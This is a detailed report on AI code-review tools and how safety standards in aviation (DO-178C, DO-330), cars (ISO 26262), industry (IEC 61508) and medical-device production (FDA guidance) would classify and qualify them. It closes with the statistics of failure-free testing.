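# AI code review and similar developer tools: when basic operational boundaries are enough and when assurance must be stricter

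## What is an AI code reviewer, and why is it usually called low-risk?

An AI code reviewer is a tool built on a large language model that reads a proposed change to a program and comments on it, accepts it, or rejects it. Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from huge collections of text, including source code, and produce text in response to text. The tool does part of the work that programmers have long done for one another, which is to check a colleague's edit for mistakes before it enters the shared code.

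These tools are now common. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many software teams keep their code, sells one as part of its Copilot assistant. In March 2026 GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every change. Use of AI-assisted review has since grown by more than 90% in a year, according to GitHub's annual statistics as reported by the Japanese technology site @IT in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). The pressure to use these tools comes from the volume of code, which in most teams has grown faster than the number of people available to review it. In September 2026 teams on GitHub merged nearly four times as many changes as a year earlier, as Kumari reported in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as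 platforms expand capacity*.

### How a change reaches users

A team keeps its program in a repository, which holds all the files and the history of every edit. To alter the program, a programmer works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then proposes to merge the result into the main version. GitHub calls this proposal a pull request, and engineers at Meta call it a diff. This report uses "change" for both.

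The author describes what the change does and, at Meta, how to test it, then asks one or more colleagues for a review. Every time the author uploads new code, servers build the program and run its automated tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the results against the right answers. Programmers call this continuous integration (CI), and it often includes a scan for security holes.

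Somebody then reviews the change. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this work into stages. The team first decides which changes to review first. The reviewer gathers background (the affected files, the related issue, the history), then judges whether the logic is correct, whether the code follows the project's standards and whether it brings new risks. If the reviewer objects, the author revises the change, the tests typically run again, and this repeats until the reviewer is satisfied and the change goes into the main version.

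*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases code in stages after it is merged, starting with a small trial deployment called a "canary", while engineers watch the logs for problems. If they find any, they roll back. Reverting a change means undoing it after the merge, which is mechanically easy because the repository's history keeps the old lines.

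Code review has purposes besides finding faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also lists spreading knowledge through a team, training newcomers, and governance, meaning control over what enters the code. An AI reviewer can comment on a faulty line without doing much for these other purposes.

### Inside the reviewer

Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, built a simple AI code reviewer. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes its five steps. First, the tool fetches a list of recent changes, and a developer picks one. Second, it extracts the files and the edited lines. Third, it finds the whole function (a named block of code that does one job) around each edited line. Fourth, it sends that function to a language model with a prompt. Finally, it saves, summarises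 and displays the answer.

The prompt is written in plain English. Ericsson's "simple" version asks for a succinct analysis, with comments only on significant concerns and none if the code is satisfactory. It forbids describing what the code does or writing new code. Most of the instructions are prohibitions, and they match the problems Ramesh and colleagues had seen in the models, which were long-winded, invented function names and generated code by default.

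Commercial products build on each of these steps, starting with the trigger. *Code Review*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, can be set for each repository to start a review when someone opens a change, after every upload, or only when someone asks for one in a comment. Copilot reviews changes only on request unless an administrator has turned on automatic reviews.

The bigger difference is in context. Ericsson's model received one function. Copilot receives the edited lines with the change's title and description, can explore the rest of the repository, and reads linked issues, so it can flag code that looks reasonable by itself but does not meet the issue's requirements. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's internal reviewer works significantly better with access to the whole repository than with the edited lines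 alone. This is to be expected, since an edit can be correct in itself and still break code in another file.

Teams can add their own context through instruction files in the repository. Anthropic's product puts the contents of a file called REVIEW.md in the prompt of every model instance in the review, as the highest-priority instructions. A team might use this file to prohibit email addresses in log entries or to limit the tool to five trivial remarks per review. Copilot also reads instruction files, and GitHub notes that it takes them from the author's branch, so an author can alter the reviewer's instructions in the same change it is reviewing.

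The newer systems send several prompts, whereas Ericsson sent one. Anthropic's runs a group of agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. An agent is a model that can take a series of steps by itself, such as opening files. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses up to seven agents, specialising in areas such as security, performance and documentation. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), each has a narrow prompt with a section stating what not to flag.

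AI code reviewers produce more findings than developers want to read, and some are wrong. GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot may raise false alarms, meaning it reports problems that do not exist. Anthropic's system therefore checks each finding against how the code behaves, drops those that fail, removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts each as a comment on the relevant line. At Cloudflare, a coordinating agent does the same job and verifies findings against the source code.

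Some of the doubtful candidates that filtering discards will be real faults. Each of these is a miss, meaning a fault in the change that the reviewer did not report. Copilot leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews, and the change's author cannot tell from this whether the code was clean or the tool missed something.

Long before language models, programmers used static analysis tools, which check code against fixed rules without running it. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of detecting a possible division by zero. The same code always produces the same warnings, and anyone can look up the written rule behind each one. But the rules don't account for what the author meant the code to do. If a change is described as leaving out refunded orders but the code counts them, the code breaks no general rule. A language model given both the description and the code might catch the mismatch.

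The trade-off is that nobody can list in advance which faults a language model will report, and a second run over the same code may produce different comments. A team can gain confidence in a static analyser partly by reading its rules, but with an AI reviewer it has to rely on trying the tool out and limiting what it can do. Most teams run both, and Anthropic's documentation suggests instructing the AI reviewer not to report anything that CI already enforces.

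### Commenting, blocking, approving

How much power the reviewer has over the code depends on a setting, and the model behind it can stay exactly the same.

In advisory use, the tool only comments, and a person decides whether to merge the change. This is the default in both products. Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count towards a repository's required approvals. Anthropic's check always ends with a neutral result, so it never blocks a merge, even if the review crashes or times out.

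A team can also let the findings block a merge. Anthropic publishes a machine-readable count of serious findings with each review, and a team can set its CI to reject any change with a count above zero. A false alarm then stops work until someone overrides it, instead of only taking a moment to read. A missed bug does no more harm than before, provided that a person still has to approve the change. The team also has to decide what the gate does when a review crashes, because a crashed review has no serious findings either.

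Approval is a much bigger step. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that, since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths, and an approval lapses when the author adds new code. If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot's can now be enough. When the change is then merged without a person having reviewed it, that is autonomous approval. Meta's reviewer already both comments for human readers and accepts or rejects changes within a larger system that merges low-risk ones automatically.

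Here a missed fault becomes worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm only sends the change to a person, while a missed fault enters the main version without anyone checking it.

A description of a product can therefore go out of date even if the product's model hasn't changed. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* calls Copilot's role advisory and states that it does not approve changes. This was always true until September 2026, but now it is true only of the default setting. Anthropic has kept its own reviewer advisory, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says approval is "still a human call".

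### A sales dashboard and an infusion pump

Two hypothetical repositories illustrate the stakes. One holds the code for an internal sales dashboard, a web page where a company's managers look up orders and revenue by region. The other holds the control software for an infusion pump, the bedside device that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate.

Suppose a programmer tidies up some arithmetic in both programs and accidentally drops a unit conversion in each, and the same AI reviewer misses both faults. On the dashboard, one region's sales now appear in cents instead of dollars, so they look a hundred times too high. The error is obvious on the chart, a manager complains, and the programmer reverts the change within hours. A less visible error would be worse. If the figures were 3% too high for a whole quarter, somebody might order stock or pay bonuses based on them, but the damage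 would still be limited to money and some embarrassment.

In the pump, the code now treats micrograms as milligrams, so the device delivers a thousand times the intended dose. With some drugs, the patient could die before anyone investigates. Reverting the change fixes the repository, but the pumps on the wards keep running the faulty version until someone updates them, and neither fix removes the drug already in the patient.

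Consequence is the worst harm that could foreseeably follow if the tool fails. The same tool misses the same flaw in both cases, so the consequence differs only because the code is used for different purposes.

### The case for calling it low-risk

The argument for calling an AI code reviewer low-risk, when it only comments on the dashboard, is that it can help a team catch more faults without causing it to miss any. A person still reads the change and decides, and the tests run whatever the tool says. If a fault gets past both, a staged release limits how many people meet it, and a revert removes it. On this view, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and a miss leaves the team where it would have been without the tool, with a colleague reading a change that has no warning on that line.

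If that is right, it would be wasteful to demand a detailed specification (a written statement of what the tool must do, on which inputs, and what it must never do) or extensive assurance (evidence, and an argument based on it, that the tool is fit for a stated use). Both take effort, and the failures they would prevent do little harm. The team still needs operational boundaries, which are limits on what the tool may read, run, send or change, enforced outside the model. For example, the tool's access key might let it post comments but not merge code.

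The argument is a good one, but it depends on several premises, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. A person who understands the code reads each change before the merge and makes the decision.
2. That person reads as carefully as they would have if the tool did not exist.
3. There is an independent check, meaning a later test or review that would catch the tool's error without relying on the tool, and it covers the kind of fault in question.
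4. Faults come to light soon, and a revert undoes the harm as well as the code.
5. A wrong comment costs only the time it takes to dismiss.
6. The tool can do nothing except comment.

A fair number of changes already get no human review, so the first premise is false for them. In the public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, about 14% of merged human-written changes had no human review. For changes written by AI agents, the share was over 50% in mid-2025 and fell towards the human level by early 2026. Company teams may well be stricter, but they are under strain too. At Meta, lines per change have risen by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, and Adams and colleagues report that a falling share of changes gets a review within 24 hours.

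This strain also complicates the comparison with a team that has no tool, because the same tool can help or harm depending on the team's habits. Suppose the dashboard team adopted an AI reviewer because nobody had time to read everything. Some changes would otherwise have gone in unread, so even a mediocre reviewer is an improvement. But if people used to read every change and stopped once the tool arrived, each problem it misses now does harm that a colleague might have prevented.

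The fifth premise, that the tool cannot leave the team worse off, is false when an author accepts a suggested edit that adds a new fault to the code. Copilot's comments often include an edit that the author can apply in a couple of clicks, and GitHub warns that these edits may be wrong or contain security vulnerabilities.

The dashboard usually meets the fourth premise, except when somebody has already acted on a wrong figure. The pump never meets it. Even if its developers kept the reviewer strictly advisory and had a careful engineer approve every change, they would still have to rely on catching the fault before release.

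## How do aviation, car and medical-device rules decide how much a tool must be checked?

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices cannot count on undoing a bad change after release, so they have to find faults beforehand. Over several decades, these industries have written standards for how thoroughly developers must check their software, and rules for the tools those developers use, such as compilers, test generators and code checkers. The committees behind most of these rules did not have language models in mind, but the rules cover an AI code reviewer in much the same way as any other code checker.

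### Grading by consequence

The standards for the software itself set requirements according to the harm a failure could do. DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept as a way to show that aircraft software is safe, has five levels. *DesCert* (2022) lists them by the severity of a failure: catastrophic (Level A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and no effect (E). *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the flight control computer as a typical Level A case, because its failure could destroy the aircraft and kill the people in it. Each level has a list of objectives that the developer must meet, and higher levels have more objectives.

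ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Developers derive the level from a hazard analysis of how bad the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the ASIL as a degree of required rigour, since it determines which testing techniques and documents the developer needs. A class called QM, for "quality management", falls below ASIL A and requires no safety management.

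Under this approach, called graded rigour, the developer has to produce more evidence when the possible harm is worse. The lowest level on each scale, Level E or QM, requires only ordinary good practice. The sales dashboard would be at that level if either standard applied to it.

Tools need a further rule because they don't run on the aircraft and can do harm only through the software they help produce. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, describes two ways this can happen. A tool can put a defect into the software, as a faulty compiler might, or fail to detect an existing one, as a faulty code checker might. In either case, the damage depends on how the team uses the tool's output. If engineers verify a compiler's output by hand, they can relax or drop the requirements on the compiler, but a code checker must meet stricter requirements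 if they rely on it to skip some tests.

So a tool's classification depends on consequence and reliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. The statement appears in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

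### Aviation: verify the output or qualify the tool

In safety standards, tool qualification is the formal process of establishing that a development tool can be relied on. Under DO-178C, developers have to qualify a tool only if they claim "certification credit" for it, meaning that the authority accepts the tool's result as evidence that the developer has met an objective.

*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, explains that a team needs to qualify a tool only when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish the standard. It wrote the paper because drone developers had complained that qualification kept them from using helpful tools. A compiler, which translates source code into the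 instructions a processor runs, influences the final program more than almost any other tool. Yet typical aerospace projects do not qualify their compilers, because they test the resulting program anyway.

If a tool does need qualification, DO-178C sorts it by one of three criteria, and a companion standard called DO-330 sets out the work:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. An example is a program that generates source code from diagrams.
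- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the check that the tool itself performs.

In *DO-330/ED-215*, Pothon (2013) describes a checker that compares source code with the project's coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the team claims only that the code conforms to the standard. Now suppose a static analyser shows that a program never divides by zero. Criterion 3 applies if the team only stops looking for such divisions by eye, but criterion 2 applies if it also deletes the tests that feed zeros into the program. DO-178C relies on successive checks, which Pothon calls filters, so that one can catch what another misses. A team that uses a tool to justify skipping a different check removes a filter,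 so it needs more confidence in the tool.

The criterion and the software level together give a Tool Qualification Level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) includes the mapping:

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error and also replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
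|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The amount of work varies a lot across this table. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, and considers DO-330 less daunting than it looks because most tools are TQL-5. At that level, the team writes down what it needs the tool to do and tests that the tool does it, but needs no record of how the developer built it. At TQL-4, according to Pothon, the tool's requirements must describe everything the tool can do, with some detail about its architecture, and somebody must verify that the tool meets them. A team that cannot get this information from the supplier may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it must give up the extra credit and keep the other checks.

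A tool that only looks for errors never needs qualification stricter than TQL-4, even on flight control software. This leniency makes sense if other checks follow the tool, but it would be hard to defend for an AI reviewer whose approval was the last check before release.

EASA's 2026 discussion paper applies the same reasoning to AI tools. A tool "may not require qualification" if its outputs are fully and independently verified. An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper does not call for qualification just because a tool uses AI. It is not binding, and EASA leaves the details to rules for each part of aviation.

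### Cars: would anyone notice the tool's mistake?

ISO 26262 uses a different calculation but produces a similar result. The team describes exactly how it will use the tool, including the configuration and computer environment, and then gives the tool two ratings for that use.

The first rating is tool impact (TI). A tool is TI2 if it can introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it can do neither. The second is tool error detection (TD), the team's confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown.

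Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL), which is the amount of confidence the team needs to have in the tool:

| | TD1: mistakes very likely caught | TD2: medium | TD3: low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: cannot affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: can insert or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool's TCL describes how much confidence the team needs in the tool, not how good the tool is. At TCL1, the team needs little confidence in the tool and does not have to qualify it. TCL3 is the most demanding level, and it applies by default when the team does not know whether it would notice the tool's mistakes.

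The ASIL of the car's software affects how the team chooses to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, but not the TCL itself. For a TCL3 tool used on ASIL C or D software, Bagnara shows that the standard highly recommends either validating the tool or having developed it under a safety standard. It also recommends, less strongly, evaluating how the supplier developed the tool and "increased confidence from use", meaning a good record in earlier projects. A vendor's claim of tens of millions of completed reviews is at best evidence of this last kind, which carries less weight at ASIL C and D, the most safety-critical levels, than at lower ones.

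Validation means testing the tool against its functional specification, in the user's own environment and in the precise configuration that the user will run in production. Bagnara puts the number of tests in the thousands for a checker of MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for writing safer programs in the C language, and in the tens of thousands for a compiler. An independent party then reviews the result. Suppliers can sell a kit that makes all this much cheaper, but the responsibility stays with the user, and Bagnara dismisses talk of "certified tools" as a marketing hoax. (He is chief technology officer of BUGSENG, which makes a code checker, so he has an interest in how people see these kits.)

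ISO 26262 makes fewer distinctions than the aviation rules about what a tool can do, since inserting an error and missing one both count as TI2. But it is more detailed about the checks on a tool's output. DO-178C only separates verified output from unverified, while ISO 26262 also allows for checks that catch some mistakes and miss others, as most test suites probably do.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the running program. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can become part of the running program. The team must assess how much it relies on each T2 or T3 tool.

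### Medical devices: who checks the materials?

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) current guidance on the software that manufacturers use to make medical devices and run their quality systems is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, issued on 3 February 2026. A quality system is the set of procedures and records that keeps products up to specification. The guidance lists artificial intelligence and machine-learning tools among the kinds of automation that manufacturers can apply it to. It is not binding, and its stated aim is that validation should be no more burdensome than the risk requires.

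The manufacturer first identifies what it intends to use the software for, and it can do this separately for each function. In FDA's example, if staff use a spreadsheet only to record the temperatures of a curing process, installing it properly and assessing the vendor may be enough. If the spreadsheet also contains a custom formula that calculates whether the process is working, the manufacturer may have to validate the formula too. The validation requirement doesn't cover software for general business purposes, such as email or accounting, and most likely wouldn't cover the sales dashboard either.

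Next, the manufacturer has to consider the reasonably foreseeable ways each function might fail, including unlikely ones such as a power cut. A function poses a "high process risk" if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. FDA acknowledges that risk lies on a spectrum, but its guidance uses only two categories and counts "intermediate" risk and below as not high. The assurance effort should match the possible harm to a patient or user if the process risk is high, and the risk to the production process if it is not.

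In one of two examples, a company's planning software automatically reorders manufacturing materials and has them delivered to the right point on the production line. If the software fails, the wrong materials may arrive. That is a quality problem, but a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them and should reject the wrong ones. The manufacturer therefore rates the feature as an intermediate risk, which counts as not high.

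In the other example, a similar feature does the same ordering but also checks the materials itself, without a qualified person looking at them first. A mix-up could put the wrong material in a finished device, so the manufacturer rates the feature as high process risk and needs a level of assurance that matches that risk.

The ordering part could be identical in both systems. The second system also has an automated check that the first lacks, but it still gets the worse rating because that check is part of the same feature whose failure it would need to catch. FDA's list of generally high-risk functions includes those that determine whether a product is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review". A code reviewer that comments differs from one that approves in the same way.

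The guidance does not cover software that is part of a device, such as the infusion pump's control code. For that code, FDA refers manufacturers to its older guidance on software validation, and the international standard IEC 62304 also exists. The guidance does cover code used in the pump factory, such as a program that measures the flow rate of each finished pump and passes or fails it. An AI reviewer that examines changes to this program would most naturally count as a development tool that supports production. FDA says such tools often carry lower risk. Its example is a tool for building test scripts, which poses a low risk because it works in a separate test environment and its failure would only cause delays.

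It is less clear whether the guidance covers an AI reviewer used on the pump's own code. The reviewer is not part of the device, but FDA describes supporting tools mainly in connection with production and quality-system software. A cautious manufacturer could apply the same test anyway by asking whether a qualified person would still catch the fault.

### One reviewer with two jobs

Take one AI reviewer, with the same model and the same prompt, and give it either of two jobs on safety-related code. As an adviser, it comments on changes, and an engineer still reviews every change in full. As a replacement, it accepts or rejects changes, and no engineer reviews them. The schemes classify it roughly as follows:

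| Scheme | Adviser | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 (aircraft) | No qualification | Criterion 3 and TQL-5; criterion 2 if the team also drops other checks, which means TQL-4 at Levels A and B |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | TI2 with TD1, so TCL1 and no qualification | TI2 with TD2 or TD3, so TCL2 or TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 (industry) | T2, with little reliance | T2, with heavy reliance |
| FDA guidance (production software) | Not high process risk | High process risk if a missed fault could foreseeably compromise safety |

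Only IEC 61508 keeps the reviewer in the same class for both jobs, because it classifies tools by what they can do to the program. Even under that standard, the team would have to justify relying more heavily on the replacement.

Some of these entries involve judgement. Under ISO 26262, the rating for the replacement depends on what the remaining tests would catch. The standard is for cars, but the same reasoning applies to the pump. If the automated tests compare the dose delivered with the dose entered, they would expose a missing unit conversion that the reviewer had overlooked. They might not expose a fault that appears only when two alarms sound at once. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) considers related tools, those used to train and test the neural networks in cars. It warns that these tools' errors will be hard to detect by other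 means, so several of the tools may be rated TCL2 or TCL3.

An advisory tool gets lighter treatment only if its output is verified in full. Suppose an engineer routinely reads only the AI's comments, deals with them, and merges the change if there are none. The tool is still set to "advisory" and a person still does the merging. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software exempts a tool that looks for errors from qualification only if the independent verification includes confirmation of the activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. Here that activity is the search for faults. The comments record only what the search found, so somebody has to search the code again to confirm that it missed nothing.

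An AI reviewer's output is harder to verify than that of a tool that writes code. A team can read and test all the generated code, but a reviewer's most important result is often that it found no problem, and the team can only verify that by repeating the review. So under the aviation rules, a team that wants to avoid qualifying an AI reviewer loses the labour saving it hoped for. The tool might still catch something the engineer missed, which may well be worth having on pump software.

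Letting the tool replace part of a human review also counts as relying on it. If engineers read closely only the files that the AI flagged and skim the rest, the tool has reduced a required process. The same is true if they read every file but don't look for certain kinds of fault because the AI checks for them.

The classification changes again if the author accepts an edit suggested by the AI reviewer, even with a single click, because the tool has then contributed to the program. In aviation, this moves the tool from the mildest column of the table to the strictest, criterion 1. Under IEC 61508, it puts the tool in class T3. On Level A software, unverified edits would call for TQL-1, with all 76 objectives. A team can avoid this fairly easily by reviewing and testing the edit as though a junior colleague had written it.

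### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Even a team willing to do the work for the replacement would face difficulties. Olivier Charrier of Wind River, which makes software for aircraft and other embedded systems, described them at a London workshop in June 2026. He pointed out that AI results are probabilistic, while qualification requires tools that behave predictably. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) also asks how the developer trained the model, whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms and misses to expect, and whether anyone can explain how the model reached a decision.

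Variable output may be the least serious of these obstacles. A team could adjust the model's settings so that the same change nearly always gets the same comments, but the tool would then keep missing the same faults. Tan (2026) writes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that "repeatability is not validation". A team could accept some variation if it knew how often the tool misses a serious fault. It could estimate that rate by testing, but establishing that the rate is low takes a great many tests. Tan adds that such an estimate holds only for a fixed configuration and for cases like those tested.

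The fixed configuration is a bigger problem. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that safety standards require each new version of a tool to be requalified, which is slow and expensive, while language models change quickly. EASA's guidance on airborne software is a little more flexible. The developer should analyse the impact of a new tool version and use that analysis to decide what to check again. With an ordinary program, an engineer can see which lines changed and work out what they affect. A new version of a language model may differ in billions of numbers, none of which has a meaning an engineer could look up, so the safe choice is to test everything again.

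An AI reviewer's configuration includes the model, the prompt and the instruction files that teams keep in the repository. Copilot reads those files from the author's branch, so a team that wanted to qualify Copilot would have to lock them first. It would also need a vendor willing to keep one version of the model available for years.

The lack of complete requirements seems to be the hardest obstacle to remove. A team validates a tool by testing it against a specification. For a MISRA C checker, the rulebook and the definition of the C language provide that specification, and the team can trace each test to a rule. For an AI reviewer, the requirement is something like "report the serious faults in this change", and nobody has a list of all the serious faults a change could contain. EASA acknowledges in its 2026 paper that developers may struggle to describe the behaviour of such systems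 fully through requirements. Tan notes that for some engineering work, competent experts can legitimately disagree about whether a result meets the requirement. Programmers have similar disagreements about code reviews.

A language-model reviewer might be able to qualify at TQL-5, which treats the tool as a black box, so it matters less how the model was trained. The team needs to specify only the functions it relies on. For instance, it could require the reviewer to report every call to the pump's dosing function that passes micrograms where the function expects milligrams, and then test that thoroughly. But if a team can define a fault this exactly, a conventional static analyser can probably find it too. The best reason to use a language model is to find faults for which nobody has written a rule, and for those faults the team has nothing to validate the tool against.

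The difficulties get worse at TQL-4, which a team needs if it wants to drop other checks on the most critical software, because the requirements must then describe everything the tool can do. However, *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) explains that a compiler with a built-in tool for measuring test coverage (how much of a program the tests exercise) does not have to reach TQL-4 as a whole. The developer can qualify only the relevant part if they can show that the other parts cannot interfere with it. A language model does not have separate parts like this. The same network looks for unit errors and does unrelated tasks such as writing poems, and developers cannot yet isolate one function from the other.

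### What teams can do instead

Charrier says "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes, which amounts to using the AI as an adviser. Tan describes the same arrangement more formally, with the AI giving advice and an authorised person producing the result and answering for it. Neither treats the person as a guarantee that the work is correct. Tan warns that a recorded human acceptance does not establish correctness, and EASA writes that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, since people can trust a system too much or too little.

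Another option is to check the AI's output with a trusted conventional tool. DO-330 already discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Tan demonstrated the idea by analysing the structure of an aircraft wing section, dividing the job into 17 units of work. For one unit, an AI wrote a program that draws the part. Before anyone could use the program, its result had to pass 23 checks against an approved description of the geometry, which Tan had fixed before the run. It passed them all on the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. Some stress results were favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer, so under Tan's rules those criteria went to an engineer instead of being passed.

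Tan ran the demonstration himself, on one small case, and does not claim that it would satisfy a certification authority. The approach is also better suited to AI that produces things than to AI that reviews them. A team could require the reviewer to support each reported fault with a failing test, which would show whether the fault was real, but there would be no such test for faults the reviewer did not report.

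Evidence suggests that a second language model is not a reliably independent check on those. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Two such models may therefore overlook the same fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers.

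Developers of safety-critical software are nonetheless using AI to check code. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant that writes and checks code at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. The company's code must go through review, be traceable to a requirement and pass checks before it enters the repository, and the researchers built the assistant around that process. In a pilot on live projects, developers used the checking function most, running it on their own existing code as well as on code from the AI. They did not fully trust its output, which is rather reassuring because the case for leaving such a tool unqualified depends on people continuing to check.

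### Where the new standards stand

Two sets of drafts could eventually give teams more specific rules. One, ISO/IEC 22440, deals with AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. It follows a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, whose scope included using AI to "design and develop" safety-related functions. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, the planned Part 1 of ISO/IEC 22440 also covers using AI to verify those functions, and code review is a form of verification.

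The draft also has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* from ELISA, the project that organised the London workshop and promotes the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. This is the closest thing any of these fields has to a future rulebook for AI reviewers, but the draft is not finished. Part 3, which contains examples, was at the committee-draft stage when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it on 11 April 2026.

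In aviation, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE has been working since 2019 on a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's August presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

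ED-324 may be less relevant to AI code reviewers than its prominence suggests. Its title refers to aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning", so it is mainly about AI on board aircraft, whereas a code reviewer runs on a server at the developer's office. EASA is also preparing its own rules. It published a first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for each domain of aviation. EASA has set out its position on independently verified tools in a conference paper, and those requirements may make it a rule.

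## How much evidence does each level of consequence demand?

A rating such as TQL-5 or TCL2 determines what work a developer must finish, but finishing that work doesn't measure how often the tool fails. If a team tests the tool many times without a failure, the team can calculate how high the true failure rate might still be. The same calculation gives the minimum amount of testing needed to support any claim about the rate.

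### Counting failure-free trials

If a tool fails each trial independently with the same probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool that fails 1% of the time would pass 100 trials in a row 37% of the time, so 100 clean results are weak evidence that a tool's failure rate is below 1%. The same tool would pass 300 in a row only about 5% of the time, so a team that sees 300 clean results can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

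For the general formula, let α be the risk of being fooled by luck that the team will accept, which is 5% for 95% confidence. The team needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no larger than α. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So it takes roughly 3/*p* independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*.

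| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. These counts assume the tool never fails during the trials. If it fails once, the team needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1% claim.

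Each trial of an AI code reviewer's miss rate uses a change that the team knows contains a serious fault, and the reviewer passes if it reports the fault. Clean changes only measure false alarms. A reviewer that misses a good share of faults will fail within the first few trials, and the team should then estimate the miss rate instead of trying to show that it is tiny. If the reviewer misses 40 faults out of 100, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, a crude estimate but good enough for the dashboard team.

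### Where testing runs out

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

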